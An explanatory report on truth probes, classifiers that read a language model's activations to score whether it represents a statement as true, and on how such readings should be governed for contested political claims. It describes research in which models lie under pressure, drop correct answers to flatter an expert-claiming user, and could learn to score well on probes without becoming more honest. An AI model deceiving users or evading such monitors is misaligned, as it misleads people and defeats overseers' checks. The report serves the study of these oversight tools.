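# Governing the use of AI truth probes on politically contested questions

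## What is a truth probe, and how can it conflict with an official position?

A truth probe is a small classifier that converts the numbers a language model computes while processing a statement into a score between 0 and 1. A high score indicates that the model internally represents the statement as true. Researchers built early probes to learn how language models represent facts, and later ones to detect when a model's answers conflict with its internal representations. Most of this work uses plain facts, such as which country a city is in. But a probe returns a score for any sentence, including "massive voter fraud occurred in the 2020 election", and the score may contradict what a government, a party or a public agency states as fact.

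### Activations and the linear probe

A language model predicts the next piece of a text from the pieces before it. As Keller and Eisenmann explain in *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026), the model first cuts the text into tokens, which may be whole words or fragments. A common method splits "unhappiness" into "un", "h" and "appiness". The model turns each token into a vector, an ordered list of numbers, and passes the vectors through a stack of layers that mix in context from earlier in the text. The vector for "bat" may start with features of both sports and animals, then lose the animal features if "baseball" came earlier. The final step converts the result into a probability for each possible next token.

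The numbers in these vectors are the model's activations. Llama 3.1 8B, a fairly small model from Meta, has 4,096 of them per token at each of its 32 layers. No single one of them stands for "true". In many models, though, the activations for true statements and those for false statements fall on opposite sides of a flat boundary, so a weighted sum can separate them. A linear probe is that weighted sum. Marks and Tegmark (2023), in *The Geometry of Truth*, worked with simple statements of this sort, and their method shows the usual steps:

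1. Collect labelled statements. Marks and Tegmark took large cities from a geographical database and wrote one true and one false sentence for each. "The city of Baghdad is in China" carries the label false.
2. Run each statement through the model and record the activations, written h, at one layer and one token. They chose the punctuation mark that ends the sentence, because their earlier experiments suggested that the model gathers information about the whole statement there.
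3. Fit the formula p = σ(w·h + b). The weights w hold one number per activation, and w·h means multiplying each activation by its weight and adding up the results. The constant b shifts the total, and the function σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)) squeezes it into the range from 0 to 1. The standard fitting method, logistic regression, adjusts w and b to make the sum of −log p over the true statements and −log(1 − p) over the false ones as small as possible.
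4. Keep w and b fixed and apply the formula to a new statement. The resulting p is the reading.

Suppose a model has two activations instead of thousands, and their values for "The Danube flows through Vienna" are h = (2, 1). Suppose also that the fitted probe has w = (1, −0.3) and b = −0.2. Then w·h + b = 2 − 0.3 − 0.2 = 1.5, and p = 1/(1 + e^(−1.5)) ≈ 0.82.

A reading of 0.82 means that the activations lie on the side of the boundary where the fitting put statements labelled true, at a moderate distance from it. If the probe is well calibrated, about 82 percent of statements that resemble its training set and score near 0.82 are labelled true. This does not mean that the claim has an 82 percent chance of being true, or that 82 percent of experts accept it. The calibration also depends on the proportion of true statements. A score of 1.5 before squeezing corresponds to odds of about 4.5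 to 1, assuming that half the training set is true. If only one in ten statements were true, the same score would, other things equal, belong to a true statement only about one time in three.

The probe's user must also choose a threshold, the score above which a reading counts as positive. The Danube statement passes at a threshold of 0.5 but not at 0.9. *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation* (Casademunt, Cywiński and colleagues, 2026) set the threshold so that a probe for dishonest answers would flag 1 percent of ordinary chat responses. The user has to decide how many false alarms to tolerate, because the activations don't determine that.

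A harder problem is determining what the probe's weights pick up. Marks and Tegmark acknowledge that simple, uncontroversial statements cannot separate "true" from "commonly believed", or from what educated people believe. Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues (2025) give a reason to take this seriously in *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models*. They trained a tiny model on sequences in which correct facts appeared beside correct facts and random errors beside errors. The model learned to separate the two because detecting an early error helps to predict what comes next. "Truth" in that experiment is the answer that occurs most often for a given subject in the training data. The frequent answer, the accepted answer and the true answer coincide for the location of Paris, but they may differ for a politically contested claim, and the probe's reading alone gives no way of knowing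 which of them it tracks.

The labels can also be politically contested. Marks and Tegmark's list of cities includes "The city of Sevastopol is in Ukraine", labelled true. Russia annexed Crimea in 2014 and governs the city as its own. The label is defensible, and most governments would agree with it, but using it means taking a side in a dispute between states.

### Scoring statements and flagging answers

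A truth probe scores a statement regardless of who wrote it. Another kind of probe flags a model's own answers as dishonest, and it needs different training data. Casademunt and colleagues trained a probe of this second kind on 306 pairs of exchanges. In the pair they print as an example, the model replies both times that the world's largest mammal is the blue whale, but one instruction asks for accurate information and the other for false information. Because the reply is true in both cases, the probe can learn from such a pair only how the activations change when the model is instructed to deceive, not how to tell true statements from false ones.

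*Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes truth probes, lie-detection probes and deception probes, which also cover misleading behaviour without a direct lie. Testing any of them on lies requires a standard for what a lie is. The paper uses the model's default belief, which is the answer the model gives consistently over five samples, in its usual role as a helpful assistant and with no incentive to lie. A model can also adopt a persona, which is a role or viewpoint it takes on because of its instructions or the conversation. Under the paper's definition, a model with the persona of a conspiracy theorist lies when it asserts that the Moon landing was a hoax, even though it is doing what the user asked.

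They also discarded every question on which the default answer disagreed with the established facts. Nobody can do this for a contested claim without first deciding who is right.

### Sincerity and accuracy

A model's answer is sincere if it matches what the model internally registers as true, and accurate if the claim is in fact true. *The MASK Benchmark* (Ren, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025), a test of whether models lie under pressure, defines this difference using the model's statement S, its belief B and the truth T. A lie requires S ≠ B and the intent that someone accept S, while inaccuracy means B ≠ T. The benchmark estimates B without looking at activations, by asking the model about the same fact three times in neutral terms and, for yes-or-no matters, adding two indirect questions.

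One test item concerns the US poverty rate in 2020, which was 11.4 percent. Suppose a model gives that figure when a user asks neutrally, then drafts a press statement for a client putting the rate below 5 percent. The statement is clearly insincere because it doesn't match the model's neutral answer. Suppose another model internally represents as true the claim that China built the Great Wall mainly for symbolic purposes. If it says so, its answer is sincere but wrong. If it tailors its answer to a military historian and says the wall served for defence, the answer is insincere but correct.

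A truth probe gives evidence about what a model registers as true, so it bears directly on whether the model's statements are sincere. It bears on their accuracy only if what the model registers is a good guide to the subject, which is usually part of the dispute on contested questions. *Truthful AI* (2021) distinguishes honest systems from truthful ones and observes that an account of AI honesty first needs an account of AI beliefs. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) adds that honesty is "operationally undefined" where researchers lack insight into what a model assesses to be true. So if a probe has picked up how popular a claim is instead of whether the model registers it as true, it does not measure sincerity either.

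### What a reading can disagree with

Most simply, a truth probe can conflict with the model's own answer. Qwen3, a family of models from the Chinese company Alibaba, usually gives false answers about the treatment of Uyghurs in Xinjiang but occasionally answers correctly. Casademunt and colleagues infer that the models have the knowledge and that their training suppresses it. A low truth reading on one of the false answers would support the same inference, but Ghosh found in *Truth probes follow the persona, but the answer doesn't go through them* (2026) that the activations a probe reads may play little part in producing the answer.

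A probe's reading may also contradict an official position, meaning what a government or its agencies state as fact at a given time. The reading is not independent evidence against that position, because researchers need facts from outside the model to mark its answers as true or false. For Qwen3, Casademunt and colleagues took those facts from GPT-4.1-mini, an OpenAI model, and used Google's Gemini 3 Flash as a second check. A Chinese official could object that this sets American models against Chinese ones. That objection may well be wrong, but only evidence about Xinjiang can show that it is.

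When a probe reading contradicts expert consensus, the model or the probe is more likely to be wrong than the consensus. For instance, health researchers might revise an estimate after the model's training data end, and the model would still give the old figure and represent it internally as true.

These conflicts can occur together and support different conclusions. Suppose a labour ministry says unemployment fell last year, and independent economists agree. A model also says it fell, but the probe gives that statement a reading of 0.1. The model may be repeating a claim it does not internally represent as true, even though the ministry is right.

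### Contested facts, contested values and mixtures

A contested empirical claim is a claim about facts on which political camps or official bodies disagree. Whether massive fraud occurred in the 2020 election is one, because evidence about ballots bears on it. Whether abortion is wrong is a dispute about values, which data cannot settle. In *Persona Perspectives*, Kozlowski, Mintz and Lee (2026) fitted separate probes for the two domains. For the truth probe, they had a language model write 9,192 statements from Wikipedia articles, after screening out controversial subjects, and held back 1,840 for testing. For the morality probe, they used 8,000 first-person actions, such as telling a supervisor about a genuine illness or lying about one, and held back 400. They then applied the probes to 360 controversial claims and 300 controversial actions, and the readings shifted with the political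 persona they gave the model.

Many political sentences fall between the two. "Immigration raises crime" looks empirical, but its truth depends on choices the sentence leaves open. In an invented town of 100,000 people with 5,000 offences a year, 10,000 immigrants arrive and commit 300 offences in their first year, while everyone else behaves as before. Total offences rise from 5,000 to 5,300, but offences per thousand residents fall from 50 to about 48, so "immigration raised crime" and "immigration lowered crime" are each correct on some measure. People also disagree about which offences to include and whether a neighbourhood should care about totals or rates, and some of that disagreement is about values. A probe returns one number for the whole sentence, with no indication of which measure it reflects. Splitting the sentence into narrower claims before scoring would help, although whoever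 splits it can then influence the result.

### Four uses, in rising order of consequence

The stakes of a reading depend on what someone does with it. In a private audit, a developer or a hired evaluator examines a model and keeps the findings mostly to itself. Developers already look inside their models this way. In the system card for Claude Opus 4.6, its report on testing the model, Anthropic describes experimenting with several methods for interpreting activations. The later card for Claude Mythos Preview covers emotion probes and signs that a model is aware of being tested. *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (2026) uses lie detection as one of its case studies, with roughly 5,000 transcripts for each model. A wrong reading at this stage mostly wastes some of the auditors' time.

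A developer could go further and train the model on the readings, rewarding it when its answers agree with the probe. The probe's errors would then reach every user, and users would not see where they came from. The model might also learn to score well on the probe without becoming more honest. *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse* (2026), a paper on probes for hacking requests, still lists training on probe scores as future work and calls robustness against evasive models an open question.

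A label would show users the probe's reading, perhaps as a note that the model's internal state does not match its answer. The note would be about whether the model is sincere, but many readers would take it as a correction of the facts. That difference matters a good deal when the question is about an election or a vaccine.

Truth probe readings have the most serious consequences when a government body uses them as evidence in an enforcement case, which could end in fines or a ban. A regulator might cite them to argue that a company trained its model to mislead the public, or a ministry might cite them to argue that a model is biased against the ministry. The accused party would want to know who chose the probe's labels and threshold.

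### Present use

As of early December 2026, no laboratory, regulator or court has publicly reported using a truth probe to settle a political dispute. Cost and engineering are not the obstacle, since Google already uses probes in the public version of Gemini. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes work that informed that deployment. The probes are meant to detect attempted cyberattacks, and a score above the threshold can trigger a countermeasure. They need little extra computation because the model has already computed the activations. Governments have also begun to study related tools. *Did you lie?* (Cooney, Africa and Irving, 2026), from the UK's AI Security Institute, concludes that current lie detectors cannot support high-confidence claims about what models believe.

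The nearest political case is a chatbot that the US federal government launched on its website America.gov on September 29, 2026. *Trump's new AI website America.gov said Biden won 2020* (Weissert, 2026) reported that the chatbot contradicted President Trump on the 2020 election, climate change and term limits, and that the White House then made it stop answering some political questions. *Ask Trump's AI chatbot who won in 2020* (Lotz, 2026) reported that some users got answers while others got refusals. The chatbot continued to debunk other claims by the president, according to *US government's new AI chatbot pulls back from debunking Trump* (The Straits Times, 2026).

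That dispute concerned answers that anyone could read, and a probe would have added something only after the refusals began. An auditor with access to the model's activations could then have run "Joe Biden won the 2020 election" through it and checked whether the probe's reading stayed high. A high reading would have suggested that the model still represented the claim as true. It could not have shown who ordered the change, or whether a government may decline to have its own chatbot discuss the matter. Nobody has yet had to rule on such a reading, so the question of who should decide what it means has not yet come up in practice.

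## How reliable are truth probes on uncontested facts?

Truth probes distinguish true from false statements very well when the statements are short, plainly worded and similar to those in the training set. They do worse, sometimes no better than guessing, when the wording, the conversation or the kind of falsehood changes. These limits appear even on facts that nobody disputes, so they apply at least as strongly to disputed ones.

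Someone who sees a reading of 0.95 for "The Danube flows through Vienna" and concludes that the river does flow through Vienna relies on three steps:

1. The probe tracks a stable feature of the activations, which also separates true from false statements outside the training set.
2. That feature represents truth for the model, and not something that merely went along with truth in the training set, such as familiar wording or agreement with the user.
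3. What the model registers as true is in fact true.

The sincerity question depends on steps 1 and 2, and the accuracy question depends on all three. If each step holds 90 percent of the time when the earlier ones hold, all three hold only about 73 percent of the time (0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9).

Most studies report AUROC, the chance that a probe scores a randomly chosen true statement higher than a randomly chosen false one. A perfect probe has an AUROC of 1, random guessing has 0.5, and a probe that ranks every false statement above every true one has 0.

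### Early work and early objections

Marks and Tegmark tested whether particular activations affect whether a model labels a statement true. They gave a model the false sentence "The city of Chicago is in Canada" and replaced some of its activations with those from the same sentence about Toronto. Replacing the activations at the end of the sentence pushed the model towards answering "TRUE", so those activations affect its answer. They also checked whether a probe might only be detecting probable text. Llama 2 70B tended to give true sentences a higher probability than false ones when the sentences were plain statements about cities (a correlation of 0.85 between probability and truth), but a lower probability when they were negated (−0.63). This is because after "The city of Paris is not in", the model gives "France" a higher probability than any other country, although it makes the sentence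 false. A probe that classifies both sets correctly therefore cannot be relying on probability alone.

The best-known early objection also concerned negation. In 2023, the philosophers Levinstein and Herrmann showed that an earlier probe failed on statements containing "not". A probe that had learned only to associate "Danube" with "Vienna" would fail this way, because it would give a high score to "The Danube does not flow through Vienna".

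A recent re-test shows that the objection had merit and that better training data can partly answer it. *How High Is 0.6?* (2026) compared Marks and Tegmark's probes with a classifier that used only the wording. After training on "x is larger than y", the probe for the 13-billion-parameter model got 7 percent of "x is smaller than y" statements right, and the probe for the 70-billion-parameter model got 55 percent right. After training on both forms, both probes scored 97 percent on Spanish–English translations, while the wording-only classifier scored 49 percent. *The Anatomy of a Truth Direction* (2026) describes a later finding by Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler that helps explain these results: models represent truth along two directions in their activations, one of which depends on whether the sentence is negated.

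Human labels are another weak point, since a probe trained on them may learn what people believe. Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, tried to do without them. Their method, contrast-consistent search, turns each question into two texts, one answered "Yes" and one answered "No". It then looks for a probe whose scores for the two texts, p⁺ and p⁻, behave like probabilities, by minimising this sum over all questions:

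[p⁺ − (1 − p⁻)]² + min(p⁺, p⁻)²

The bracket is zero when the two scores add up to 1, and the other term is zero when one of them is 0.

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023) proved in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* that this formula is not specific to truth. A probe can satisfy it perfectly by detecting any yes-or-no property of a question, such as whether the question has an even number of letters. If the probe gives p⁺ = 1 and p⁻ = 0 for questions that have the property, and the reverse for the rest, the sum is zero, the best possible value.

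Farquhar and colleagues found the same problem in practice when they showed a model film reviews and added, at random, that a character called Alice thought the review was positive or negative. The resulting probes predicted Alice's opinion and no longer detected whether the review itself was positive. In another test, Alice gave wrong answers about companies because she "doesn't like capitalism". Nearly half the probes predicted her answers, although the probes differed only in their random starting values. Farquhar and colleagues expect models to have features for the beliefs of different political groups, since these help to predict text on the internet.

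The result applies to probes trained without labels. Ordinary logistic regression trained with labels worked well in all of the researchers' experiments. They concede that the probes in the film test may only have detected whether two words matched.

Liu, Casper and colleagues (2023), in *Cognitive Dissonance*, found that lying is usually the wrong explanation when a probe disagrees with a model's answer. They compared probes with direct answers from two small models, GPT2-XL and GPT-J, on three sets of questions. The probes were more accurate on all three, but on two of the sets the probe and the model rarely contradicted each other confidently. More often, the model was confidently wrong while the probe was unsure, or each did better on different questions. On science questions, GPT-J's answers were right 84.1 percent of the time, its probe 88.6 percent, and a weighted average of the two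 90.5 percent. Confident contradictions were common only on the third set, where the probe also made many mistakes. The models are old and the study used a single prompt format, so the proportions may differ today, but the other explanations for disagreement still apply.

### New kinds of truth and new kinds of lie

In *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026) tested step 1 on a larger model, Llama 3.3 70B. They trained probes on five kinds of truth: definitions, empirical facts, logical inferences, facts within fiction ("Frodo carried the One Ring to Mordor") and generally accepted moral judgments. Each probe had an AUROC above 0.95 on its own kind, and the probes also worked well on the other kinds.

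Truth probes failed when the model changed its answer to please a user. Ying and colleagues asked science and mathematics questions without context, then repeated each one with a biography in which the user claimed relevant expertise, such as a doctorate, and stated a preferred answer. If the model dropped its original answer for the user's, they counted this as a lie. The probes' AUROC on these lies was about 0.55, barely better than chance.

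The result was about as poor, with an AUROC around 0.55, when the prompt told the model to pretend to be a dishonest person. In this test, true statements counted as lies because the user had asked for false ones. A probe that tracked only truth, regardless of the instructions, would have ranked the statements backwards, with an AUROC near 0. The actual result suggests that the readings mixed the truth of a statement with what the user expected to hear.

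A single probe trained on all the kinds together did well on every one, so the activations do contain a direction that works for all of them. But finding it required examples of each kind of lie, and an auditor may not know in advance which kinds a model tells. The training that turns a raw text predictor into a chat assistant seems to make probes transfer less well between kinds. Before that training, probes fitted on other kinds of truth had an AUROC of 0.74 on flattering answers for both the 70B and the 8B Llama model. Afterwards, the AUROC was 0.62 for the 70B model and 0.59 for the 8B model.

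Judging a model's own free-form answers is harder than judging prepared statements. Bhandari, M R and colleagues (2026), in *Generalizable Probes for Detecting Factual Correctness in LLMs*, suspected that probes for this task rely on clues such as the length of the answer. They added the word "True" or "False" after each answer and trained the probe to tell whether the added word was right. Each word followed correct and incorrect answers equally often, so the probe could not use length or style to predict the label. Probes trained this way on one set of trivia questions mostly outperformed conventional probes on two other sets, but their AUROC there ranged only from 0.57 to 0.74. The models had only two to three billion parameters, and results may be better with larger ones.

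### Sensitivity to wording and labels

Haller, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Knowledge is Brittle*, altered true and false statements with typos, negation, unusual word order and translation into French and Spanish. Probes for Llama 3.1 8B had an AUROC of at least 0.96 on the original statements, but the score fell steadily as the wording became less like the model's training text. Haller and colleagues fitted new probes to each altered set, so the decline came from the activations themselves and not just from using an old probe on unfamiliar wording. The decline occurred even on questions that the model answered correctly.

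Other evidence is less bleak. *Investigating Linear Probe Robustness to Linguistic Register, Medical Specialty, and Corpus Shifts* (2026) found that changing the register of medical questions left the truth direction largely intact, but the probes failed under negation and on a different collection of questions. Since a ministry, a newspaper and a campaign leaflet can word the same claim differently, an auditor should score several versions and report how much the scores vary.

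A probe's judgments can also depend on how its training statements are labelled. Dies, Maynard and colleagues (2025), in *Representational Stability of Truth in Large Language Models*, trained probes on 16 models with a mixture of true, false, fictional and invented statements. One invented statement was "The city of Norminsk is located in Jamoates". They first labelled the invented statements as not true, then relabelled them as true and retrained the probes without changing the models. This reversed 4.8 percent of the probes' judgments about cities, 12.2 percent about medicines and 40.6 percent about the meanings of words. Most of the reversals about words went from true to not true. Relabelling statements from well-known fiction reversed at most 8.2 percent of judgments.

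The 40.6 percent figure shows how much labeling one group of statements differently can affect judgments about others. It is not an error rate, because nobody would choose to label nonsense as true. On a political subject, where the labels themselves are disputed, the choice of labels alone could change the result.

### Readings that reverse during a conversation

In *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026) fitted a factuality probe to Google's Gemma 3 27B using basic yes-or-no questions, such as whether sound travels through a vacuum. Because the probe might learn only which answer the model was about to give, they included versions in which the user had declared an "opposite day" and wanted every answer reversed.

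The researchers then replayed scripted conversations to the model. In one, the assistant talks about the spiritual power of chakras and ends by describing itself as a god. The probe's readings on basic science questions stayed roughly the same, but on questions about chakras it came to score the false answers above the true ones. The model's own answers shifted similarly, with accuracy falling from 77.8 percent to zero on chakras but only from 99 to 95 percent on general facts. When the script had two copies of a model argue over whether they were conscious, the readings swung back and forth with whichever side was speaking. The readings changed much less when the script was a science-fiction story openly presented as fiction.

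Lampinen and colleagues interpret this as role-play rather than a change in the model's knowledge. They tested only a few conversations, and a smaller, four-billion-parameter Gemma model showed little change. Adarsh, Maistro and Lioma (2026), in *How Context Shapes Truth*, found a related effect in four other models. Adding a written passage rotated the truth direction, and rotated it further when the passage contradicted what the model had learned.

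A probe reading therefore applies to a statement in a particular context. If the reading is quoted without the preceding conversation, it can be most misleading about the subject of that conversation, and a check on basic facts would not reveal the problem.

### Statements that are neither true nor false

A standard truth probe sorts every statement into true or false. In *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models*, Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad (2026) argue that this leaves out a third class, "neither". Let K be everything a model has learned, and P(φ | K) the support K gives to a statement φ. Then φ counts as true for the model if this support reaches some threshold, and as false if the support for "not φ" reaches a separate threshold. If both fall short, φ is "neither".

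Suppose both thresholds are 0.8, and a model's training data give a support of 0.5 both to the claim that the virus behind COVID-19 escaped from a laboratory and to its negation. The right class is then "neither", which a two-way probe cannot output. The probe might return 0.5, but as Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad point out, that score can also mean that the probe cannot separate true from false in that region of the activations. It might also return a much more confident score. In their tests, two-way probes often confidently classified statements such as "The city of Staakess is located in Marbate" as true or false, although neither place exists.

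Their alternative trains three probes, one each to separate true, false and "neither" statements from the rest, and combines their scores into three probabilities. It then uses held-out labelled examples to give each claim a set of possible labels that includes the right one at a chosen rate, such as 90 percent of the time. If the set contains both "true" and "false", the result does not show which is correct. Across 16 models, this method did better than the two-way probes, and it carried over better to new subjects.

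For claims with unsettled evidence, adding a third class, "neither", could prevent a serious misreading. Suppose a health ministry says that a new drug shortens hospital stays, but the trials so far conflict. If a two-way probe gives the statement 0.2, the model appears to represent it as false, when the model may not have adequate support for either side. The ministry's critics could cite that score as evidence against the statement, but they couldn't use a result of "neither" that way.

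So far, researchers have tested the third class on the wrong kind of uncertainty for this purpose. The model's training data contained nothing about the city of Staakess, but it probably included thousands of pages arguing both sides of the virus's origin. Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad call for more natural examples. *Ignorance Is Shared, Knowledge Is Private* (2026) has a similar gap. It describes a probe that distinguished known from unknown questions with an AUROC between 0.89 and 0.95 before the model generated any text, but the comparison excluded questions that fell between the two.

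### Does a reading show what a model believes?

Levinstein and Herrmann also raised a conceptual objection. A set of beliefs should be consistent, but consistency isn't enough to identify a model's beliefs, because other sets of claims are also consistent, such as what most encyclopedias print or the opinions of a well-drawn fictional character.

Beliefs also guide behaviour, and the evidence that truth directions do so is mixed. Marks and Tegmark could change a model's verdict by replacing activations. But when Ying and colleagues pushed activations along the direction shared by all the kinds of truth they studied, the model's preference for correct answers became slightly weaker. Pushing along directions specific to one kind of truth made it stronger. The model may therefore make little use of the most general truth direction, even though a probe can read it.

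Some models may also have no internal representation of correctness for a probe to find. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) observes that a model must represent whether it will refuse a question, since it makes that decision itself, but need not represent whether its answer is correct, since that also depends on the world. In the small models tested, activations predicted correctness at most about three percentage points better than simple features of the question did.

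Farquhar and colleagues set aside the debate about belief. They care that something inside a model leads to consistently successful predictions, and that people would like to access it. This position is reasonable for a researcher who wants to catch errors, but it works less well for a regulator who accuses a company of making its model insincere. That accusation assumes the model holds a view different from the one it states, and the company could accept every measurement and still deny that the model holds such a view.

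### What a reading can support on ordinary facts

A probe with an excellent AUROC can still misjudge many individual statements. *Social Priors* (2026) applied one fixed truth probe to 15 fine-tuned versions of Qwen3-32B, with 200 new true and false statements for each. The median AUROC was 0.96. But when the threshold was set to let 1 percent of false statements pass as true, the median share of true statements that passed was only 50 percent. Letting 5 percent of false statements pass raised that median to 76 percent.

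Suppose someone scores 1,000 true and 1,000 false statements at the stricter threshold. About 500 true statements and 10 false ones pass, so a pass is strong evidence that a statement is true. The other 1,490 include 500 true ones, so failing to pass is only weak evidence that a statement is false. If only one statement in ten were true, about 15 percent of the statements that passed would be false.

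A probe also has to provide information that people can't get from reading the answer. *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?* (2026) found that a classifier using ten features of the visible text matched or beat activation probes on free-form answers. On a puzzle designed so that the text gave no clues, the probe scored 0.70, compared with 0.59 for the model's own output. *Detecting Errors in Large Language Model Responses* (2026) found that adding activations to the information in two models' outputs raised AUROC, but only by 0.03 and 0.06 on multiple-choice questions and by less than 0.01 on another task.

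On ordinary facts, a high probe reading is good evidence that a model represents a statement as true if the statement is short and plainly worded, resembles the probe's training set, concerns something the model has learned about, and comes with no earlier conversation. It is also fair evidence that the statement is true, because models get most such facts right. Gemma 3 27B answered 99 percent of Lampinen and colleagues' general questions correctly when no conversation preceded them. However, reference works such as atlases settle these questions more directly, and researchers need them to check the probe.

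## What do truth probes report on politically contested claims?

When the model is given no political instructions, truth probes give high readings to most of the contested claims that American liberals tend to endorse and low readings to many of those that conservatives tend to endorse. A single sentence telling the model to answer as a conservative can push the typical reading for the liberal claims well below 0.5. At least four explanations could account for this pattern, and the readings alone do not show which is right. Researchers can use an atlas to correct a probe that misjudges the location of a river, but the two sides of a political dispute don't accept the same reference source.

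### The persona study

The main evidence comes from Kozlowski and colleagues, who applied probes trained on uncontroversial statements to contested claims. GPT-5-mini, an OpenAI model, wrote the training statements in pairs that differ by only a few words. In one pair, the true statement describes *2001: A Space Odyssey* as a science fiction film and the false one calls it a romantic comedy. The researchers gave the probed model no persona when they collected the activations used to train the probes.

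The 360 contested claims cover 12 topics, including election integrity, climate change and the COVID-19 pandemic. They form 180 opposing pairs, and GPT-5-mini predicted which claim in each pair liberals would endorse and which one conservatives would. The researchers ran every claim through Llama 3.1 8B with no instruction, with the instruction "Respond as an American liberal Democrat", and with the matching instruction for a conservative Republican. They used the same probes throughout, so any change in a reading had to come from a change in the model's activations.

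The researchers used three kinds of probe. The first was an ordinary linear probe. The second used eight features from a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks activations into more interpretable parts. The third used the model's representations of hand-picked words such as "accurate" and "erroneous", in case the other two had learned some quirk of the training statements.

On ordinary facts, the probes were right 94 to 99 percent of the time with no persona. Personas made little difference, except that the autoencoder probe fell from 97 to 88 percent under the conservative one. On the contested claims they made a large difference:

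| Claims and probe | No persona | Liberal persona | Conservative persona |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liberal claims, linear probe (median reading) | 0.86 | 0.98 | well below 0.5 |
| Liberal claims, autoencoder probe (median reading) | 0.68 | 0.75 | well below 0.5 |
| Conservative claims, all three probes | – | much lower than under the conservative persona | higher, but many still read as untrue |

The rise from 0.86 to 0.98 is larger than it looks. The probe compresses raw scores into the range from 0 to 1, and these two readings correspond to raw scores of about 1.8 and 3.9. An equal drop in raw score would have taken the typical liberal claim from 0.86 to about 0.43.

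The researchers also asked the model directly whether each claim was true. With no persona, it tended to affirm the liberal claims and challenge the conservative ones, which matched the probe readings. Even with the conservative persona, it rarely denied that climate change is real, which is consistent with the probes still reading some conservative claims as untrue under that persona. Because the readings and answers leaned the same way, the probes did not uncover a general political view different from the one the model expressed in its answers.

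Nobody checked the study's party sorting against a survey of voters, and Kozlowski and colleagues describe it as a set of hypotheses. They did not label the contested claims true or false, so the study measures how the probes' readings move, not how often they are right. Seven other models, from four families, showed broadly the same pattern, although one probe on the smallest moved significantly in the wrong direction on the conservative claims. All eight models have between 4 and 70 billion parameters, and none is among today's strongest. Both personas are American, so the results may not carry over to countries with other party divisions.

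### Does a persona always move the readings?

Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026) found much smaller effects with historical characters. In *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*, they gave Llama 3.3 70B the personas of ten historical figures and five typical people of past eras. They then scored false statements that each character would have believed, such as "The luminiferous aether transmits light waves" for Charles Darwin, and compared them with false statements on similar topics that the character would have rejected.

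The model played the parts convincingly, but the readings changed little. Claims the character would have accepted scored slightly higher than claims the character would have rejected, but they stayed on the false side. Further training on 300 in-character answers raised the readings for the accepted claims by only 0.05, on a scale where 0 is the average false statement and 1 the average true one. When a user challenged such a claim, the trained models stood by it only 14 percent of the time.

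Two differences between the studies could explain the contrast. First, modern texts agree that there is no aether but disagree about election fraud, so a political persona may have more material to draw on. Second, Sturgeon and colleagues read the activations at the end of the statement, while Kozlowski and colleagues read them at the last token of the prompt, just before the model answers, and found that persona effects were largest there. In a related analysis of word meanings, averaging over all the tokens after the instruction roughly halved the differences between personas. Part of the political swing may therefore reflect the model preparing its answer. Testing both kinds of claim at both reading points could separate the two explanations.

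Even an instruction with no political content can change the direction that a truth probe learns. Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026) found this effect in *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* when they asked a model to assess whether statements were correct.

Leaving out the persona doesn't produce a neutral reading either. *Political Bias Audits of LLMs Capture Sycophancy to the Inferred Auditor* (2026) reports that models guess what an unidentified questioner wants to hear. On partisan survey questions, they named the Democratic answer as that person's preference 75 percent of the time. When the questioner claimed to be "an ordinary American answering a survey", the models' answers moved slightly to the right. This shift was small compared with the effect of an openly partisan questioner. Still, it means an auditor who reports only the no-persona reading has chosen a context,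 and that choice can be a means of influence.

### Truthfulness training and political tilt

An earlier paper, *On the Relationship between Truth and Political Bias in Language Models* (Fulay, Brannon and colleagues, 2024), found a political tilt in reward models trained only to prefer true statements. Reward models score candidate answers so that developers can train a chat model to produce higher-scoring ones. The researchers trained three sizes of a model called Pythia on each of four datasets, 12 combinations in all. The datasets covered facts from Wikipedia, science questions, questions designed to elicit common misconceptions, and simple facts written by other language models.

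The researchers then had these reward models score 13,855 pairs of political statements, each with a left-leaning and a right-leaning statement on the same topic. In 11 of the 12 combinations, the left-leaning statements scored higher on average, and the gap usually grew with model size.

Fulay and colleagues tested two obvious explanations for the tilt: political content in the training data and writing style. Political content made up about 2 percent of one dataset and less than 1 percent of the others, and they removed what they found before training. Style could be responsible if, for instance, false statements and right-leaning statements both contained more negations. A very simple model that uses only short runs of words reproduced the tilt on the machine-written facts, so style probably explains that case. The model did not reproduce the tilt on the other three datasets, and Fulay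 and colleagues do not settle what causes it.

The tilt also varied by topic. Left-leaning statements did best on climate, energy and labour unions, while right-leaning ones scored higher on taxes and the death penalty. Many of the pairs express policy positions, and no fact settles whether a state should execute murderers. Factual accuracy cannot explain a preference on such a question, so something else must have contributed to the scores.

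This is indirect evidence about truth probes, because training a reward model changes the whole network, while fitting a probe leaves the model unchanged. But the experiment shows that politically neutral training data do not guarantee politically neutral scores.

### Four explanations for a lopsided reading

**One side's claims are more often false.** Hagendorff (2025), in *On the Inevitability of Left-Leaning Political Bias in Aligned Language Models*, argues that honesty training must tilt a model to the left because some falsehoods, such as denying climate change or the efficacy of vaccines, are more common on the far right. If so, an accurate probe should give lopsided readings, and correcting them would make the probe less accurate. The argument is strong for those examples, but it does not show that all 180 pairs in the persona study follow the same pattern. A list with more questions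 that the left tends to get wrong would also give a different balance.

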